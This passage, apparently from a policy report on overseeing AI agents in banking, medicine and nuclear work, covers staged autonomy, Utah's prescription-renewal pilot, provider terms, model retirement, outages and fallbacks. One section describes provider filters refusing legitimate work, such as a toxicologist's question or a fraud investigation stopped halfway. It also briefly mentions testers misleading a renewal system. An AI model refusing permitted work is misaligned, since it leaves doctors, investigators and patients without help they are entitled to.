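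People are poor judges of whether this has happened to them. Bloomfield cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Fluent text from a model could strengthen that illusion. Critics at the AI Now Institute objected to machine-written nuclear licensing documents on similar grounds, arguing that the reasoning matters more than the paperwork.

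Bloomfield acknowledges that safety cases had this problem before language models, because organisations can come to value the documents more than the judgement behind them. Bloomfield proposes that each case justify why people's understanding is sufficient for the decision, and that those involved write personal statements of what they understand, which others could challenge. This is early work, and a busy executive could ask a model to write the statement too. The executive would find it harder to fake an answer if asked in person what happens to waiting payments when the agent stops.

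Models can help with narrower jobs, such as turning a written rule into one that software can enforce. Suppose the bank's policy is to hold a payment if the payee is new or the amount is over $5,000. If the model writes "and" instead of "or", the software won't hold a $4,900 payment to a new payee. Ferrando therefore wants formal checks on any rules a model translates this way, and wants the enforcement itself to stay formal.

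A model may be most useful for raising doubts about the case. A mistaken doubt wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a bad argument written by the model may hide the gap that the reviewer was supposed to find. The bank can therefore let the model criticise the case fairly freely, but should be much more careful about letting it write the argument.

### Extending authority in stages

A bank doesn't have to choose between a drafting tool and full autonomy on the first day. It can increase the agent's authority in four stages:

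1. In parallel running, which is another name for shadow deployment, the agent's decisions have no effect.
2. With approval of each act, an investigator confirms every decision before it takes effect.
3. With sampled review, the agent acts within low limits and staff check a random sample soon afterwards.
4. With autonomy, the agent acts within its full limits, and staff watch the monitors and check samples less often.

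Parallel running shows how good the agent's decisions are, but fraudsters can't learn from them because no money moves. Having investigators approve each action tests the connection to the payment system but gives less evidence about the agent's judgement, since they may accept wrong advice. Sampled review is the first stage where criminals can profit from the agent's mistakes, so the bank might begin with a limit of $200 per payment instead of $5,000.

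Each permission can have its own stage, as with the OCC's risk tiers. The bank should decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage, such as an error rate above 2% in a month's sample of fraudulent payments, because it will be reluctant to make that decision once it has reduced the number of investigators. It also needs to keep enough investigators to take the work back.

Some tools should stay at the second stage, including the one in Case B if its vendor relies on the FDA exemption.

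### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged approach with real patients. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state can waive some of its own laws for such trials. The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

The software checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Medical Economics (2026) reported that an approved prescription renewal typically covers 30, 60 or 90 days and costs the patient $4. According to News From The States, the software can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled or addictive drugs. These limits are sensible examples of least permission.

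In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If Doctronic proves consistently safe, a second phase begins in which a clinician reviews the renewal soon after the software issues it. According to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), reviewers also analyse each disagreement between physician and software and assess its risk.

Accounts differ on how long the first phase lasts. Medical Economics reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, while Drug Topics (2026) mentions only the first 250 requests. The difference matters because physicians would learn little about how the software handles thyroid medicines from reviewing 250 blood pressure renewals.

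The state has published pass marks for Legion, another company in the programme. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review Legion's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out, and Legion needs them to agree with more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the pass mark rises to more than 99%. After that, the company moves to monthly reviews of random samples.

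| Legion's stage | Most disagreements allowed | Disagreement rate that remains plausible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | 4 | About 3.6% |
| Next 1,000 requests | 9 | About 1.6% |

These tests are reasonable for moving up one stage, but not for removing doctors. A tool with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass the first test about 13% of the time. The tests also count all disagreements equally, although wrongly refusing a renewal and wrongly approving a dangerous one have very different consequences. Doctors may also agree too readily if they see the tool's answer first, so they should decide at least some requests without seeing it.

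The results so far provide little evidence about autonomy. In January, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). By spring the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States, but outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The lack of incidents is reassuring about the software and physicians together, but it can't show how the software would perform alone because physicians were approving every renewal.

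They were still doing so in July, when *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. It would be most useful to know how often physicians overruled the software and how dangerous those cases were. The state should be able to work this out, because the agreement requires monthly reports and data on physician review, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

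Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that the programme had since grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

Utah's medical licensing board wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended. Its members had learned of the launch from the news, and Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal. Those reviews address the concern about immediate danger, but the state won't be able to rely on them once they stop.

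The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years. Agreement rates can miss this problem because each renewal could look correct by itself while the patient's condition slowly changes. Human doctors also renew prescriptions with limited information, a comparison that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made in discussing whether to require access to patients' existing health records. But a doctor's office may notice that it hasn't seen a patient for three years. Utah could add the same safeguard with ordinary software that refuses an automatic renewal unless a clinician has seen the patient within a set period.

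## Preparing for provider restrictions, model changes and outages

Model providers set their own conditions for medical and financial uses. These conditions still apply when a state waives its own medical laws to let software renew prescriptions, as Utah did. Providers can also replace the model, suspend an account or have an outage, but the deployer still owes its patients or customers the same care.

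### What providers allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has extra requirements for "high-risk" recommendations, such as proposing a drug or approving a loan. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the deployer must tell the person affected that it used AI. In Case B, the doctor's approval meets the first requirement, but the clinic must also tell the patient that it used AI, even in states where the law doesn't require this. Software that renewed prescriptions on its own would probably break the policy, even if the state had agreed to it. Case A is easier because the policy exempts internal drafting.

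Holding or releasing a payment isn't on Anthropic's list, but OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the policies mention transactions and financial activities. An agent that releases payments on its own may therefore be acceptable to Anthropic but forbidden by OpenAI. OpenAI's policies don't specify whether checking a sample of payments afterwards counts as review. OpenAI grants some exceptions, so the bank should get a written answer from OpenAI before it builds the agent.

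Providers also change these conditions. In August 2025 Anthropic said that its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs. Its current policy also covers a credit assessment that only a bank's staff see, if they use it to decide on a loan. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates this policy to 12 November 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although the company sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. The same clause makes customers responsible for following the law in medical settings, so it doesn't appear to ban medical use. But it leaves the integrator to declare the medical purpose and take on the manufacturer's duties.

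### What the contract leaves to the deployer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the clinic bought the model directly and paid 20 cents a visit for 200 visits a day, it would pay $10,000 over 250 working days. It could recover at most that amount from Anthropic if a wrong proposal poisoned a patient. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

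Both companies also offer customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover some legal claims brought by others. It covers intellectual property claims, such as a publisher suing over copied text, but not a patient's lawsuit over a wrong dose.

The customer also indemnifies the provider, and the cap doesn't apply to that indemnity. OpenAI's agreement covers claims related to the customer's own applications, so if the patient sued OpenAI, the integrator might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower but includes claims about uses that violate its usage policy. A lender that dropped the required human review of its loan decisions could therefore owe Anthropic an unlimited amount.

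| What the deployer needs | What the standard terms give |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the answers are accurate | Anthropic disclaims accuracy; OpenAI promises only that the service matches its documentation |
| A right to audit the provider | None in Anthropic's main terms; OpenAI supplies security audit reports once a year on request |
| Time to retest or leave | Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice; OpenAI's customers get five business days to decide whether to leave after a notice of materially reduced functionality |
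| Prompt news of problems | Both promise reasonable efforts to announce a suspension, but neither sets a deadline for reporting that answers have got worse |

These gaps matter because regulators set short deadlines for reporting incidents. An American bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must do so within four hours of classifying an incident as major. If a bank learns from customers' complaints that its model has deteriorated, it has already lost time it could have used to contain the damage.

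Large customers can negotiate better terms, but many other customers can't. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, reports that banks often lack the bargaining power to get audit rights or information from dominant cloud and AI companies. The groups want supervisors to stop criticising banks for failing to get information that isn't commercially available. That is fair to small banks, but a bank without this information still lacks evidence, so it should give its AI agent fewer permissions.

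### Insurance that excludes AI

A deployer's general liability insurance may not cover losses that the provider won't pay for. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any trained system that can create content or responses. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of such a system. By July, insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use the exclusions, according to Carrier Management (2026).

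A clinic usually relies on its professional liability policy to cover treatment errors, so an AI exclusion in its general policy may affect it little. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading to professional policies too, and that most customers haven't checked for them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion.

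The exclusion's wording leaves room for dispute. If the tool proposes a wrong dose and a doctor approves it, the insurer can argue that the injury arose from the AI, and the clinic that it arose from the doctor's mistake. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

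Insurance may still cover some losses. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI, though this cover often starts only after several hours. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects some insurers to charge an extra premium instead of excluding AI. The deployer should tell the insurer exactly how it uses AI and ask in writing whether the policy covers that use.

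### How a tested system changes

The most predictable change is retirement, when the provider switches off an old model to free capacity for new ones. Requests to a retired model fail.

| Provider | Published notice or minimum life | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending on 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4o: three months, ending on 14 January 2027 |
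| Microsoft | Available for at least 12 months, plus six for existing customers | GPT-4o: automatic upgrades of standard deployments began on 9 March 2026 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the second from OpenAI. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o got only three months. The Microsoft periods come from an unofficial copy of the company's page, so customers should confirm them. The information on the upgrades, which replaced the model unless the customer acted first, comes from an automated tracker, Intertwine's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

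A clinic may not receive notice that a model is being retired, because Anthropic emails the customers who use the model through its own service, which in Case B means the integrator. Amazon's Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the integrator Make warned customers that their automated tasks would fail after that date and told them which models to choose instead. A clinic's contract with its integrator should require the same warning.

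Version pinning prevents a silent switch to a newer model, but only until the provider retires the pinned version. Even before then, the provider can adjust its misuse filters, move the model to different processors or rewrite the software that serves it.

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse although the model's name stayed the same. One sent some requests to wrongly configured servers, and Anthropic later reported that it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Pinning the model version would not have protected a clinic from these faults.

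Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error, which at least makes the change easy to notice.

### Retesting after a forced upgrade

Suppose the tool in Case B runs on Claude Opus 4.5, and the integrator learns on 23 November that the model will retire in 60 days. The original validation used 3,000 past visits, which took doctors 500 hours to judge. Five doctors who can each spare ten hours a week would need ten weeks to repeat that work, but the integrator has less than nine weeks, including Christmas.

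The integrator can save most of that time if it kept the old test and the doctors' verdicts. It runs the new model on the same visits and uses ordinary software to compare the proposed drugs and doses with the old model's. If they match in 2,700 visits, the old verdicts still apply to those, and the doctors judge only the other 300, which takes 50 hours. They also judge 300 recent visits, because patients and record systems may have changed since the first test. The whole job takes two weeks.

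Some of the 300 differences will be due to chance, and running the old model a second time shows roughly how many. The shortcut works only for structured orders. Two notes can use different words and both be right, so doctors have to read them.

Suppose the old model made 30 serious errors in the 3,000 visits. The new model corrects 20 of them but makes eight new ones, so it makes 18 in total. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to eight would occur only about 4% of the time, so the new model is probably better overall. But if six of the eight new errors involve patients with poor kidney function, the clinic would be wrong to rely on the lower total alone. It could switch models and have the software block proposals for those patients, with doctors writing their orders until the integrator fixes the problem.

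If the tool is a medical device, a predetermined change control plan might cover the switch. If the new model fails the test outright, the integrator needs an alternative before 22 January. OpenAI says it may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, but a deployer can't count on that.

The deployer or integrator must keep the test set in its own storage. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool and its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026. A customer that kept the only copy of its tests there would have had to retrieve them before it could run them.

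### When safeguards block legitimate work

Anthropic acknowledges that a block by its misuse filters doesn't by itself mean the user did anything wrong. A refusal can be dangerous, even if it seems cautious. A doctor treating a poisoned patient may lose several minutes rephrasing a blocked question about lethal doses. In Case C, the agent might open a suspicious email that contains malware, and the provider's filter might stop the investigation halfway. If the bank's software lifts every hold after 24 hours, the payment will then go through with the investigation unfinished.

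Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were both released on 9 November 2026 and are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Because of these safeguards, Fable could refuse a toxicologist's question that Mythos would answer, so a hospital whose staff will use Fable can't rely on test results for Mythos.

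Access programmes are the best remedy available, because a provider can't tell a plant engineer from an impostor from the question alone. Anthropic's policy lists one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, which might help a bank's security team or a research hospital. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved cyber defenders. Neither document mentions a programme for civil nuclear work.

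Anthropic built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to separate questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. In a test on artificial prompts, which Anthropic described in August 2025, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. In live use, however, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

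For a plant operator, false alarms matter more than missed weapons questions. If the test had included 300 harmless prompts and flagged none of them, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a nuclear fleet whose engineers sent 2,000 questions a day would get about 20 false alarms daily. Artificial prompts may also be simpler than real ones, such as an engineer's question about damaged fuel with three pages of reactor data attached. The operator should therefore keep a few hundred real questions on sensitive subjects and send them to the model every week. A sudden rise in refusals would show that the provider had changed a filter, even if the model's name were the same.

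### Outages and lost access

Some of the longest recent interruptions had nothing to do with the models themselves.

| Date | What failed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI's servers lost network connections after a routine update | More than ten hours |
| 20 October 2025 | An addressing fault at Amazon's cloud business spread to many services | About 15 hours |
| 29 October 2025 | A wrong configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud network | About eight hours |
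| 18 November 2025 | A faulty file at the network company Cloudflare cut off websites including ChatGPT and Claude | About three hours, with full recovery after almost six |

In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A bank may not be allowed to do that if a contract or national law requires it to keep its data in one country.

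Access can also end for legal or political reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian refinery company Nayara Energy after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute about military uses. A federal hospital could have lost its AI note-taking tool as a result, but a judge temporarily blocked the order the next month.

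Anthropic's contract allows it to suspend a customer if the law forbids the service or makes it materially more expensive to provide, or if a supplier cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI's contract allows it to suspend a service without prior notice when reasonably necessary.

### Many firms, few providers

Choosing the most reliable provider may be right for a single bank, but it can harm the banking system if every bank does the same. Suppose 20 banks each have a fraud agent that is down one day in 100. If the agents fail independently, customers can nearly always pay through another bank. If all 20 depend on one provider, they all fail on the same day. Each bank has the same downtime either way, so none has much reason to pay to use a different provider from the others.

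When many banks use the same model, shared mistakes may be worse than shared outages. If an update makes the model miss a certain fraud technique, a fraudster who discovers this at one bank can use the technique at the others the same day. A second bank's agent would normally be another chance to catch the fraud, but an agent running on the same model is likely to miss it too.

Supervisors are paying attention to dependence on outside technology companies. Anand and colleagues report growing concern about it and quote an executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to financial markets within six months. This is one person's fear, but the dependence isn't in doubt.

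DORA lets European authorities directly supervise technology companies they designate as critical to finance. They can inspect these companies, recommend changes, and fine them if they don't cooperate. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank rents an OpenAI or Anthropic model through one of those clouds, the designation covers the cloud provider but not the company that trains the model and sets its filters.

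Britain's rules for critical third parties in the financial sector took effect in January 2025. They can require suppliers to test their resilience and report incidents, but they apply only to companies the Treasury designates. A year later it had designated none, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers. The rules do not directly protect a hospital or nuclear plant that uses the same model as a bank.

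Banks disagree about how much of this regulation they want. Some participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable called DORA too prescriptive about subcontractors. They have a point about requiring a bank to check suppliers it has no contract with. That seems a good reason for a regulator to examine each supplier once, instead of hundreds of banks sending it the same questionnaire.

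### Choosing and testing a fallback

The three cases need very different fallbacks. In Case A, the relay can wait, and an engineer can search the records by hand. In Case B, the doctor can write the note, and the clinic already has to allow time for this because some patients refuse recording. In Case C, payments keep arriving while the model is unavailable.

| Fallback | Main strength | Main weakness | How to test it |
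|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model | Nearly as capable as the first | May share a cloud or network with it | Send it some live cases every week, then all of them for an hour |
| Local model | Works without any provider and never retires | Usually less capable, and needs its own hardware | Disconnect the outside network and run the full test set |
| Manual work | Doesn't depend on any model | Slow, and staff lose practice | Work a day without AI and count the delays and errors |

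A backup model gives less protection against outages if it shares infrastructure with the first. If each model is down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of the first model's downtime comes from outages at a cloud service both models use, both are down together about 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as much. The deployer should ask each provider which cloud and network companies it depends on.

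The second model also needs its own validation, data agreements and permission for the intended use. For example, if a bank's main agent runs on Claude, OpenAI's policy might prohibit an OpenAI replacement from releasing payments on its own. The bank could still save investigators time by using the replacement to draft recommendations for them.

Organisations that fall back on manual work need to plan what staff will do first. If the bank's filters stop 10,000 payments a day, a 15-hour outage leaves about 6,250 waiting. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take more than 310 hours of staff time. But only about 325 would be above the $5,000 limit in the earlier example, and reviewing those would take about 16 hours. For the smaller payments, the bank could use its older fraud scores and fixed rules to release the least suspicious and hold the rest. Staff should handle house deposits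 and wages first.

Switching back can cause errors too. If the connection fails just after the agent orders a payment, the software may have no confirmation that the order arrived, and may send it again when service returns. The bank can test this by cutting the connection during a test payment and checking that the money moves exactly once. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework suggests testing recovery for more consequential or autonomous uses.

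Leaving a provider for good takes more preparation. The deployer needs its own copies of its instructions, test cases, logs and search index, and should make them before giving notice. OpenAI's agreement generally requires OpenAI to delete customer content within 30 days of termination. The clinic should also sign the second provider's health data agreement in advance, because negotiating one could easily take longer than the outage.
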